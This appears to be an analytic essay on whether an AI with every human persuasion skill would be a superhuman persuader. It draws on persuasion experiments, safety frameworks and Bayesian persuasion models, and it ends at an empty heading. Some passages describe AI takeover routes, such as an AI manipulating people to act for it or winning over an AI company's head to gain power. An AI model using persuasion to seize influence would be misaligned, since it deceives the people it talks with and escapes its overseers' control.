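# Whether Mastering Every Persuasion Skill Would Amount to General Superhuman Persuasion

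## The argument from many skills and the reply from ceilings

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an AI system to change people's minds, or get them to act, better than any human could. Writers on AI safety worry about it because a system with that ability could get people to act on its behalf. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, considers it central to many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. Others doubt that the ability can exist. The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems have beaten champion debaters at shifting opinions in text conversations that researchers set up and paid for, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for similar effects outside such studies and found no evidence of them.

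Some people doubt that a machine could be superhuman at persuasion in general, because persuasion may not be a single ability. Chess is one game, so a program can be better at it than everybody. But persuading a jury to acquit and persuading a shopper to donate monthly may have so little in common that there is no single ability for a machine to be superhuman at. Believers answer that a machine could learn all the separate skills. Doubters reply that the listener and the subject limit what each skill can achieve, and that mastering all of them might still not achieve much.

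### What counts as persuasion

For the purposes of this dispute, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Lying counts. Force and payment do not, and that rules out blackmail and bribery as well: somebody has to speak the threat or the offer, but the harm or the money does the work. (A bluff falls somewhere in between, and no definition handles it neatly.)

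Writers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and classes deception as manipulation, not persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a literature review, treats manipulation as a type of persuasion but separates persuasion from more direct pressure such as coercion. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote a looser definition by Burtell and Woodside, which includes any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Some forum writers go further. In the discussion of *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, one argues that getting people to do something does not require convincing them that it is good, and that an AI could work out what would make each person give in.

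If payment counted as persuasion, a rich enough system could get most people to do most things, and the dispute would be about budgets. Excluding deception would make the definition too narrow, because it would leave out part of the effect under dispute, and deception is hard to separate from honest argument in practice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debaters, canvassers and ordinary people. They found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with a change of mind, and that listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

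### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In those experiments each listener first rated their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers' platform then assigned the listener at random to a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, lasting a median of 14 minutes, and the listener rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups:

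*persuasive effect = mean agreement afterwards among those who met the persuader − mean agreement afterwards in the control group*

The control group accounts for changes in people's answers between the first and second asking that have nothing to do with the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, at 8.3 percentage points. If the control group had ended at an average of 50, the debaters' listeners would have ended at about 58. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers measured the effect on actions in the same way, by letting listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so that one percentage point equalled one penny per listener. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per listener than the control group gave, and professional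 canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

An average change of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight, or that one listener in ten moved by eighty and the rest didn't move. The share of opponents who switched sides is a better guide to whether a persuader "works on" a given person. Of the listeners who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

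The questionnaire's scale also limits how much change can be measured, regardless of how stubborn people are. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by five points at most, however good the persuader is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, picked the ten issues for their opening experiment partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to move in both directions.

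A persuader's effect depends on the channel, the time available and when the effect is measured, so any claim about persuasiveness must specify all three. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one open conversation with an AI about universal basic income moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks in which an AI assistant worked the subject into people's other conversations had about a tenth of that effect. Converted into votes on the proposal, the estimated effects are 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 for the eight weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured their listeners' opinions again after a median of ten months, an AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

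### One ability or many

A good trial lawyer, a cult founder and a street fundraiser might not be able to do one another's jobs. The lawyer addresses people who cannot leave and must reach a verdict, and faces an opponent who can reply. The cult founder spends months on people who were often already looking for something, and offers them company as well as doctrine. The fundraiser has a minute or two to get a small donation on the spot.

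Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes persuasion as "a loose family of abilities" that includes mass persuasion, relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies. This is a choice of scope and no experiment supports it, but it fits Linch's examples of peak human ability, which are different people for each skill: Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, Bill Clinton for political conversation in person, and Donald Trump for television and tweets. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, divides the field differently, into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Some evidence suggests that a method can be good at shifting opinions but poor at producing action.

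An *audience–issue pair* is one kind of listener together with one claim or action that the listener is asked to accept. A *persuasion skill* is the ability to reliably produce a persuasive effect in one such pair, or in a group of similar ones. Believers in superhuman persuasion can grant that there are many of these skills, but this is a concession. If persuasion were one general ability, a system that improved at it in one pair would improve in all of them, and believers would not need to argue that a system could master each skill.

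### The aggregation argument

The aggregation argument holds that the existence of many separate persuasion skills is not reassuring, because one system could acquire them all. Its background is *The Three AI Pills*, an August 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz (2026) could not see why anyone would expect advanced AIs to stay unpersuasive, even if such a system had only "all the advantages and skills of the various different humans" and the capacity to process more information faster.

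In the LessWrong thread under *The Three AI Pills*, one reader admitted to having believed for a year and a half that "super persuasion" made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. Another reader replied with the clearest statement of the argument from many skills. They wrote that very effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders exist, and that their ordinary talk sometimes wins agreement as if by magic. They added that perhaps no single one of them works on most people, but "most people are susceptible to someone", so the "convex hull of human persuasion ability" would be a superhuman persuader that works most of the time. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

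1. Some human persuaders have a very large effect on some listeners by talking alone.
2. None of them has it on most listeners. The people who would follow a given cult leader are mostly not the people who would buy from a given car salesman.
3. For most listeners, though, there is somebody who could persuade them.
4. A single AI system could acquire the persuasion skill of each of those somebodies.
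5. The system could tell which skill a particular listener calls for, and use it.
6. It would then do about as well with each listener as the *best-matched human*, the person who would do best with that particular audience on that particular issue. No human can do this across the board, so the system would be a superhuman persuader.

"Convex hull" is a term from geometry, and the metaphor is slightly off. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Everything inside it is a weighted average of the points. Applied to persuaders, it would contain blends, and something that is half lawyer and half preacher cannot do better with a jury than the better of the two does. The argument calls for selection instead. If *E(h, p)* is the effect that human *h* has in pair *p*, the system has to reach

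*M(p) = the largest E(h, p) over all humans h*

in every pair separately. This is the result of always sending the right person, and it usually lies outside the hull altogether. The slip does the argument no harm, but it does show how much depends on choosing correctly, a step that the comment passes over.

How many people a master of every persuasion skill could persuade also depends heavily on how much the skills' audiences overlap. Suppose that ten persuaders can each persuade one person in ten. If all ten persuade the same gullible tenth, combining their skills reaches nobody else. If each persuades an independent random tenth, about 65% of people are susceptible to at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if the groups do not overlap at all, everyone is. The commenter cites the existence of unusually effective persuaders, which is evidence that their skills are real but not evidence of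 how much their audiences overlap.

A further gap, which seems to me more serious for the argument, is that "susceptible to someone" doesn't specify the issue. A man may be easily persuaded by a car salesman even though nobody could change his mind about immigration. The conclusion follows only if most people are susceptible to someone on the particular issue about which the system is trying to change their minds.

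### The ceiling reply

Doubters rarely set out their argument in steps. Mowshowitz, who rejects it, describes it as the objection that context matters for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the experiments, give it some weight. Their 2025 paper mentions influential theories of communication that posit hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Their 2026 paper adds that existing attitudes and limited attention have always held back lasting, large-scale changes of opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. Some doubters compare persuasion to tic-tac-toe, where extra skill soon stops helping. The reply can be set out as follows.

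1. How far a listener moves depends on the listener and the issue as well as on the persuader: on what the person already believes and wants, whom they trust, and how much attention they will give.
2. Every audience–issue pair therefore has a *ceiling*, the largest persuasive effect that any persuader could have there with a given channel and amount of time.
3. Learning a skill brings a persuader closer to the ceiling. It leaves the ceiling where it was.
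4. Skill in one pair does nothing to lift the ceiling in another, so a system that owns every skill still gets at most the ceiling in each pair.
5. In many of the pairs that matter most, the ceiling is low, or the best humans already stand close to it.
6. A system with every persuasion skill might therefore achieve little that the best humans cannot, and still fail with many people on the questions where success would count.

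Most of the reply from ceilings is hard to deny. There is some largest possible effect almost by definition, even for a godlike persuader. But the reply depends on the ceilings being low or humans already being near them, which has to be checked empirically, pair by pair.

The two arguments also contradict each other less than their supporters suggest. The ceiling in any pair must be at least as high as any success a human has had there, so it can't be lower than *M(p)*. A doubter therefore can't use a low ceiling to argue that an AI would fail where the right human does well through the same channel in the same time. The ceiling reply can still cast doubt on success in pairs where no human has ever succeeded, and on large gains over the best human result.

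Even that floor may not hold for later audiences. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a conversation in which the writer's friend argued that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and push back. The writer replied that if a powerful historical figure could do it, so could an AI. But if listeners grow wary of a method once they have met it, a past success sets a floor only for audiences who have not yet seen it.

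### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that neither side usually states, beginning with what "general superhuman persuasion" means. The reader who had believed only in hypnosis and drugs later explained in the same LessWrong thread that "super" had suggested a Jedi mind trick, and that other people hear it that way too. The commenter who brought up the convex hull thought it unreasonable to demand a system that can persuade literally anyone of literally anything. Ceilings on persuasion are a nearly decisive objection to the mind trick, but a much weaker one to a system that only does as well as the right human every time.

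Headroom, the distance between the best human result in a pair and that pair's ceiling, also matters. Mowshowitz complains that people confuse the existence of an upper bound with being at or near it. The complaint is fair, but it shows only that the bound might be far off, not that it is.

The aggregation argument also depends on the assumption that a system can learn all the skills. Taking the convex hull would require a great deal of training, including feedback on what worked on whom. Such feedback is plentiful for ten-minute conversations about housing policy but scarce for founding a religion.

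Persuading many people separately may not add up to completing a larger project. Mowshowitz reports an argument over whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed rail line built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion within ten years. The policy writer Dean Ball said no. Mowshowitz said it essentially could, but not without taking over at least the government of California along the way. Legislators, landowners, judges and contractors would each have to agree to something different, roughly in the right order, and a few determined refusals could delay the line for years.

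## What "general superhuman persuasion" could mean

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes the prediction, in which Altman did not define the phrase. It has at least three meanings. It can mean that a system does as well as the best-matched human in every audience–issue pair (the *matching reading*), that it beats the best-matched human in every pair or nearly every pair (the *exceeding reading*), or that it can persuade almost anyone of almost anything (the *unlimited reading*). A system could satisfy the matching reading even if it failed to talk a particular judge out of a verdict, as long as no living person could do so either.

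### The three readings in symbols

Write *E(p, a, i)* for the persuasive effect that persuader *p* has on audience *a* when the issue is *i*. The best human effect in a pair is then

*H(a, i) = the largest E(p, a, i) over all human persuaders p*

This is the same quantity as *M(p)* in the aggregation argument, where *p* stood for the whole pair. Here the audience and the issue have separate letters because either can change without the other. *C(a, i)* is the pair's ceiling. *H(a, i)* can never exceed it, as long as both refer to the same channel and the same amount of time.

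A system *s* satisfies the matching reading if *E(s, a, i)* is at least *H(a, i)* for every pair *(a, i)*. No ceiling can rule this out, because some human can already achieve *H(a, i)* in each case.

The exceeding reading requires *E(s, a, i)* to be greater than *H(a, i)* for nearly every pair. That is possible only where there is headroom, meaning that *C(a, i) − H(a, i)* is above zero. The definition needs the word "nearly" because some pairs have no headroom. For example, any competent adult can persuade almost everybody that two and two make four, and no machine could improve on that.

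The unlimited reading requires *E(s, a, i)* to be large enough in nearly every pair to persuade almost the whole audience. A system's effect can't exceed the ceiling, so the ceilings would also have to be near the top of the scale in nearly every pair, even where the listener would be agreeing to kill a grandparent. The unlimited reading is therefore mostly a claim about how persuadable people are. If listeners have firm limits, no amount of training will produce an unlimited persuader.

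All three readings also depend on the channel. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that words that persuade when spoken by a big, scary-looking man may not work for a small child, or for something listeners take to be an AI. If *H* is the best result of a human who may turn up in person, a system that can only type may be unable to match *H* however well it writes. If both must type, matching is easier but less impressive, because most of history's great persuaders did not rely on text chat. Mowshowitz proposes giving the system tools similar to the human's, and adds that at worst the AI could tell a human what to say through an earpiece.

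### An example with three specialists

An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. A lawyer, a preacher and a fundraiser each argue for the same proposal before three audiences of equal size. The figures are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| | Audience 1 | Audience 2 | Audience 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 12 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Preacher | 3 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Fundraiser | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
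| Right specialist's method each time | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Ceiling | 14 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

The lawyer is the best single human, with an average of 7. A system that has learned all three methods and uses the right one each time averages 11. No human can do that alone, so the system is superhuman on the matching reading. But it does no better than each specialist does with the audience that suits them. The preacher would have moved the second audience by the same 11 points, and a campaign office that employed all three people and sent each to the right hall would also average 11.

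Perfect mastery of persuasion would raise the average to 13. That satisfies the exceeding reading by only two points in each hall and falls far short of the unlimited reading. An audience that started at an average agreement of 30 out of 100 would finish in the low forties. But the example assumes low ceilings, and with ceilings of 60, a system that satisfied the exceeding reading could be frightening.

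A system that moved every audience by 8 points would have a higher average than any of the three humans but would still lose to a specialist in every hall, so a high average doesn't show that a system can match the best persuader for each audience. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems out-persuaded groups of skilled debaters and canvassers. Nobody knows whether the humans in the tested pairs were the best matched to their listeners.

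The advantage of knowing every method also shrinks when most listeners are of one kind. If 90% belonged to the first audience and 5% to each of the others, the lawyer would average 11.25 and the system 11.85.

### Blending methods and choosing between them

With the same figures, the blends in a "convex hull" would do badly. Blending the three specialists amounts to picking one at random, regardless of the audience. With equal chances, the three audiences move by 6.7, 6 and 6.3 points. Moving the first audience by 12 points requires sending the lawyer every time, which moves the other two by only 4 and 5, so no mixture can reach 12, 11 and 10 together. No mixture can average more than 7 points across the three audiences, because the lawyer averages 7 and the other specialists average less.

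To average 11, the persuader has to tell the audiences apart and choose accordingly. Suppose that the system picks the right method with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the two wrong ones at random. A right choice gains 11 points on average and a wrong one gains 4, so

*average effect = 11q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 7q*

The system outperforms the lawyer only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If it guesses at random, it is right one time in three and averages 6.3, so it would do better to copy the lawyer every time.

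The aggregation argument opens with claims about how well human persuaders do with different listeners. These are all claims about *H*, and their truth doesn't depend on whether computers exist. The argument next claims that one system could acquire all the skills. Such a system would have the three specialists' rows, but it would average at most 7 if it couldn't tell the audiences apart. If it could also tell which skill a listener calls for, it would reach 11 and satisfy the matching reading.

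The argument supports nothing stronger, because none of its steps involves an effect greater than *H*. The exceeding reading also requires that greater effects are possible and that the system could produce them, perhaps by combining several methods on one listener. The unlimited reading requires the much stronger claim that, on almost every subject, almost nobody has firm limits on what they can be persuaded to accept. Gifted salespeople and cult leaders are poor evidence for that claim, since they show only that certain people will accept certain things.

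### Definitions in use

Most published scales of persuasive ability start from a comparison with humans. Linch uses four tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the peak human, and "genuinely superhuman persuasion", which means being meaningfully better than the peak in several important dimensions. The peak human is a different person in each field, so a system that matched the peak in every field would roughly satisfy the matching reading. The top tier is a less general version of the exceeding reading, because a system could qualify by beating everybody at diplomacy, comedy and television while remaining a mediocre fundraiser. Linch has no tier for persuading almost anyone of almost anything.

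In October 2026 Linch's best guess was that AI's persuasive ability was somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional. Four months earlier, Clark (2026) had put "Superpersuasion" in the title of *Import AI 462*. Both were discussing the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They differ partly because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects outside the laboratory, and partly because Linch was rating everything from sales to the founding of religions, while Clark was describing text conversations about policy and charity. Clark also noted that humans could match the AI if the researchers put artificial constraints on it. The same newsletter had used the word "superpersuasion" a year before, for a study in which a model was more persuasive than humans paid to persuade (Import AI, 2025).

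One forum writer has proposed a five-level scale that goes much higher than Linch's. The first three levels are subhuman, ordinary human and "charismatic leader", which means about as persuasive as the most persuasive people in history. The fourth, "hypnotic", has two versions. In one, the system applies a charismatic leader's ability to a great many people at once and picks what each will find most persuasive. This is close to the matching reading for each listener, but the total effect could be far beyond any human's. (*E* is an average per listener, so it doesn't reflect the number of listeners.) In the other version, which fits the exceeding reading, the system gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible.

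The writer's fifth level is arbitrary control of behaviour, where the machine makes a noise and your arm moves an inch to the left. That goes beyond even the unlimited reading, because it is not persuasion in any ordinary sense. The writer would be surprised if any level above the mass-produced charismatic leader were possible.

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI once rated models on persuasion by the level of human persuasive content they could produce at almost no cost. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "Medium" model was comparable to typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "High" model was comparable to a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define further. A "Critical" model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their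 natural interest". The framework allowed OpenAI to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated High or below.

OpenAI described only the Critical level as a "superhuman" threat, so its scale went almost directly from one extraordinarily influential human to the unlimited reading. A system that matched or slightly outperformed the right specialist with every audience would have been superhuman on two of the three readings, but OpenAI had no separate level for it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz complained that the Critical thresholds seemed too high and warned that a mistake about them could be fatal.

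The Critical definition is also ambiguous. It could mean that for almost every person there is *some* harmful belief the model could get them to act on. That may not be superhuman, because most people have at some point let a salesperson or a friend talk them into something bad for them. Or it could mean that the model could get almost anyone to act on almost *any* such belief, which is the unlimited reading. OpenAI's explanation suggests the stronger meaning, because it describes a weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

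OpenAI no longer uses this scale. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Its recent models had already reached Medium by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that it preferred to handle them through usage policies, misuse investigations and society-wide measures. A persuader that could control nation-states could surely cause harm on that scale, so the exclusion makes sense only if OpenAI had weaker persuaders in mind, or no longer thought the Critical level plausible or measurable enough to track.

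In the same revision, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels for every kind of risk, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that those levels had helped people think about what different models could do.

In 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject under the name "harmful manipulation." Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists this as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control), but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. When it announced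 the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework, which no longer tracks persuasion, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, it introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

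Google DeepMind's definition requires *E(s, a, i)* to be large enough to do serious damage in a short list of pairs. It doesn't include *H*, the term for human persuaders, so reaching the level implies none of the three readings. A system that moved each of the three audiences by 8 points could reach it without matching a single specialist, if the issue mattered enough and the system could talk to enough people. Even matching every specialist might not be enough if the ceilings in the high-stakes contexts were low. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the level is arguably a better test than a comparison with a human persuader such as Bill Clinton. But it doesn't settle whether the model is a superhuman persuader, and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory.

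### Accusations of switching between readings

Believers in superhuman persuasion often accuse doubters of attacking only the unlimited reading, and some doubters do. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is very confident that no intelligence in the universe could make him commit suicide with ten words. He is probably right, but a system could fail this test and still outdo every human in every pair, since no human could pass it either. Ten words is also very little to work with, so even the unlimited reading might hold if the system had a month of conversation instead.

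The accusation is unfair to other doubters. Mowshowitz says people commonly argue that even an idealised AI could not do better than the best human persuader, or even than a typical good one. Anyone who argues this denies the exceeding reading, and perhaps the matching reading too. The doubt expressed in the five-level scale is different, because it accepts that a mass-produced charismatic leader is possible and rejects only what lies above that level.

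Doubters can make the opposite accusation, that believers prove the matching reading and then talk as if they had proved the unlimited one. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the criticism stops. A commentator called Adi, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses people in AI safety of doing this with "superintelligence", using it sometimes for the likely result of current research and sometimes for something omnipotent by definition. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but thinks the reverse is more common, in which someone points out that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and concludes that it would be more or less normal technology.

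The "convex hull" comment comes close to making the switch that doubters complain about. Its author rejects the unlimited reading but never specifies the issue, so a system that wins agreement "most of the time" can sound like one that wins agreement on almost any issue.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is more careful about this. It looks for a lower bound, and argues that an AI would need only to do what Lenin or Bonaparte did, which it could do by backing several ambitious humans and concentrating on those who made progress. It also suggests that winning over the head of a single AI company could be enough to open up subtler routes to power. Neither plan requires persuasion in the unlimited sense, and the second hardly requires generality, since it depends on a handful of listeners. The post also predicts that a superintelligence could easily summon "vast hordes" of willing humans,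 but even that is weaker than the unlimited reading, because a persuader who wins over one person in a hundred has a vast horde if the audience is large enough.

Mowshowitz openly defends the exceeding reading, arguing that an advanced AI with similar tools would do considerably better than any human. Having every human's skills would only satisfy the matching reading, so the case for anything more depends on the AI's capacity to process more information faster. In the three-audience example, the combined skills give an average of 11, and thinking faster can add at most two points.

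## Why an audience and an issue can limit any persuader

One forum writer argues against superhuman persuasion on the grounds that domains differ in how much skill improves results. Skill makes hardly any difference in tic-tac-toe, which a child can learn to play perfectly, so nobody can be superhuman at it. It matters moderately in medicine and law, and so much in chess and mathematics that a tiny group of people dominates everyone else. In the writer's view, domains like chess are rare and usually have clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise. Persuasion is noisy and depends on context, and people resist it, so the writer expects extra skill to stop helping early.

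The writer's evidence comes from track records. Famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice, which seems to reflect being the right person at the right moment more than a talent that works anywhere. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. In sales, once someone has a fairly low level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. A commenter offered Lyndon Johnson as a counterexample, since his biography makes it hard to deny that he had an extraordinary talent. None of this is strong evidence, because politicians rarely get to start again in another country.

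Skill can matter despite noise and resistance. A strong poker player still takes a weak player's money over enough hands, and skill matters in chess even though the opponent resists every move. But unlike a chess player, who still has to move in a lost position, a listener can decline to take part and can keep their opinion even after losing the argument.

Other commenters expected a skilled persuader to achieve much more, at least with one listener at a time. One argued that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among the very best, so intelligence should help with persuasion too. The writer answered that the correlation is not that strong, and that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns where outcomes are hard to predict. The same commenters noted that the amount of personal data online might let a persuader know better than you do what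 would move you, and that people's preferences are not fully coherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will accept a series of trades that ends with the original drink, and a persuader who could see such loops could exploit them.

Comparisons with games can't settle whether an audience and an issue can limit any persuader. But economists have worked out one case exactly, and there the limit on persuasion doesn't depend on the persuader.

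### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%, and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask the experts) and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why, and revises the probability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence.

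The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can double the number of convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

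No investigation can do better. Let *p* be the listener's starting belief (a probability here, not a persuader), *t* the belief at which the listener acts, and *A* the probability that the listener ends at *t* or above. Someone who updates correctly can't expect the evidence to push them in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved. Their final belief, averaged over everything the evidence might show, therefore equals *p*. With probability *A* that final belief is at least *t*, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

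*p ≥ A × t + (1 − A) × 0*, and therefore *A ≤ p/t*

The ratio *p/t* does not depend on the persuader. The starting belief, *p*, is the audience's, and the threshold, *t*, depends on what the audience thinks is at stake. A judge who considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal will convict only if she is at least 90% sure of guilt. A control group that hears nothing stays below *t* and never acts, so *p/t* is the most that any persuader can raise the probability of action for that audience and issue.

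| Starting belief *p* | Belief needed *t* | Acts if the whole truth comes out | Ceiling *p/t* | Ceiling when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| Average | | 23% | 38% | 20% |

A perfect persuader would get these three listeners to act about 38% of the time on average, compared with 23% for someone who simply revealed the truth. Perfect skill adds 30 percentage points with the first listener but only 3 with the last.

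The last column matters more for worries about AI. When the claim is true, the ceiling is 100%, because the best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant. The whole restriction falls on false claims. If the investigation also incriminates a share *x* of the innocent, an incriminating result takes the judge to *p / (p + (1 − p)x)*. Setting this equal to *t* gives the largest share that still works:

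*x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))*

For the listener who starts at 30% and needs 90%, that is one in 21. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they ought to kill a grandparent, and would need to be 90% sure, the ceiling is about 0.1% even before considering whether the claim is true. If most people respond this way to most such claims, the unlimited reading is false.

Personal data can help a persuader reach the maximum success rate for a listener, but it doesn't raise that maximum. Suppose a listener starts out 30% confident in a claim and is equally likely to need 50% or 90% confidence to be persuaded. A persuader who doesn't know which threshold applies can succeed at most 33% of the time. Knowing the threshold each time raises the average success rate to 47%, the mean of the maximums for the two thresholds. More data about the listener can't raise it further. The economist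 Kosterina studies a related problem, in which a drug company doesn't know a regulator's starting belief and so designs its experiment for the worst case.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to persuade another language model in a version of this game. Stronger models gained more, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, made a small model about as persuasive as large ones. The listener was itself a small model, so we can learn little about people from the result.

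### Persuading in stages

Splitting the same evidence into stages doesn't raise the bound, although a persuader with a month to talk can present more evidence than one with ten words. Suppose the first stage moves the listener from *p* to some new belief *r*. The persuader's chance of success is then at most *r/t*. Since the average of *r* is *p*, the average chance is still at most *p/t*. The same reasoning applies to any number of further stages. If the judge who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, the prosecutor's maximum chance of success becomes 40% or 80%, which still averages 60%.

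Timing does matter when the facts change. Cheng and You describe a model by Ely in which a listener keeps doing what the persuader wants until they are fairly sure the world has changed. The persuader does best by staying silent until the listener's suspicion reaches that threshold and then releasing the news at random moments.

Persuading in stages can also help when the listener updates badly. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a listener whose belief starts at 50% and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. The persuader reveals the truth. If it is unfavourable, the listener drops to 25% and the persuader stops. If it is favourable, the listener rises to 75%, and the persuader repeats the same proof until the listener is nearly certain. The average belief ends near 62.5%, whereas it would stay at 50% for someone who updated correctly. A more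 elaborate scheme reaches 63.5%, and no scheme can pass 75%. This kind of stubbornness therefore makes repetition useful and raises the limit on average belief without removing it.

Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, works out which errors make timing matter. Roughly, they are those that make a listener's final belief depend on whether the evidence arrives together or piece by piece. A judge who treats every piece of evidence as if it had arrived twice is easier to persuade (the 60% ceiling rises to 76%), but the prosecutor gains nothing by spreading the evidence out. Timing does matter with a judge who gives too little weight to what they already believed, because each round of updating pulls them towards 50%, even if the round contains no news. If the judge uses only the square root of the prior odds, an empty report moves them from 30% to about 40%.

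One common error removes the limit on persuasion altogether. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a listener who doesn't realise that several reports may come from the same source. With unlimited reports, the persuader can give this listener any belief. For example, suppose a true claim always passes a test and a false claim passes it 99 times in 100. One pass is almost worthless as evidence. But a listener who hears about the same pass from 300 outlets, and counts it as 300 separate tests, goes from 30% to about 90% confidence in the claim. The persuader succeeds at least 99% of the time, even if the claim is false.

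### Lies and selected evidence

Lying doesn't necessarily let a persuader exceed the bound either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more than one who can, because a rational listener expects dishonesty and discounts what they hear. They also show that the bound holds when the prosecutor withholds part of the result, provided that whatever the prosecutor reports is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation took place. The bound no longer holds when the listener is wrong about how the persuader chose what to say.

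The table's last column shows how wrong the listener has to be for the persuader to win every time. Suppose that the prosecutor always announces "guilty", and the judge who starts at 30% and needs 50% believes that prosecutors do this for only some share of innocent defendants. If the judge puts that share at 43% or less, the announcement is enough to convict, and the prosecutor wins every case. The listener who needs 90% is safer, but only if they expect more than one in 21 false claims to look true. The listeners in the experiments with debaters were poor at noticing falsehoods.

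Selective publication can also mislead readers without any false statement. If a company runs twenty studies and publishes only the best one, a reader who thinks it ran only one will draw the wrong conclusion. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a rational politician. In their model, the lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely the lobbyist's and politician's interests agree. Real industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational or because lobbyists can distort the results. The real payoffs may also differ from those in the model.

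### Changing what the listener wants

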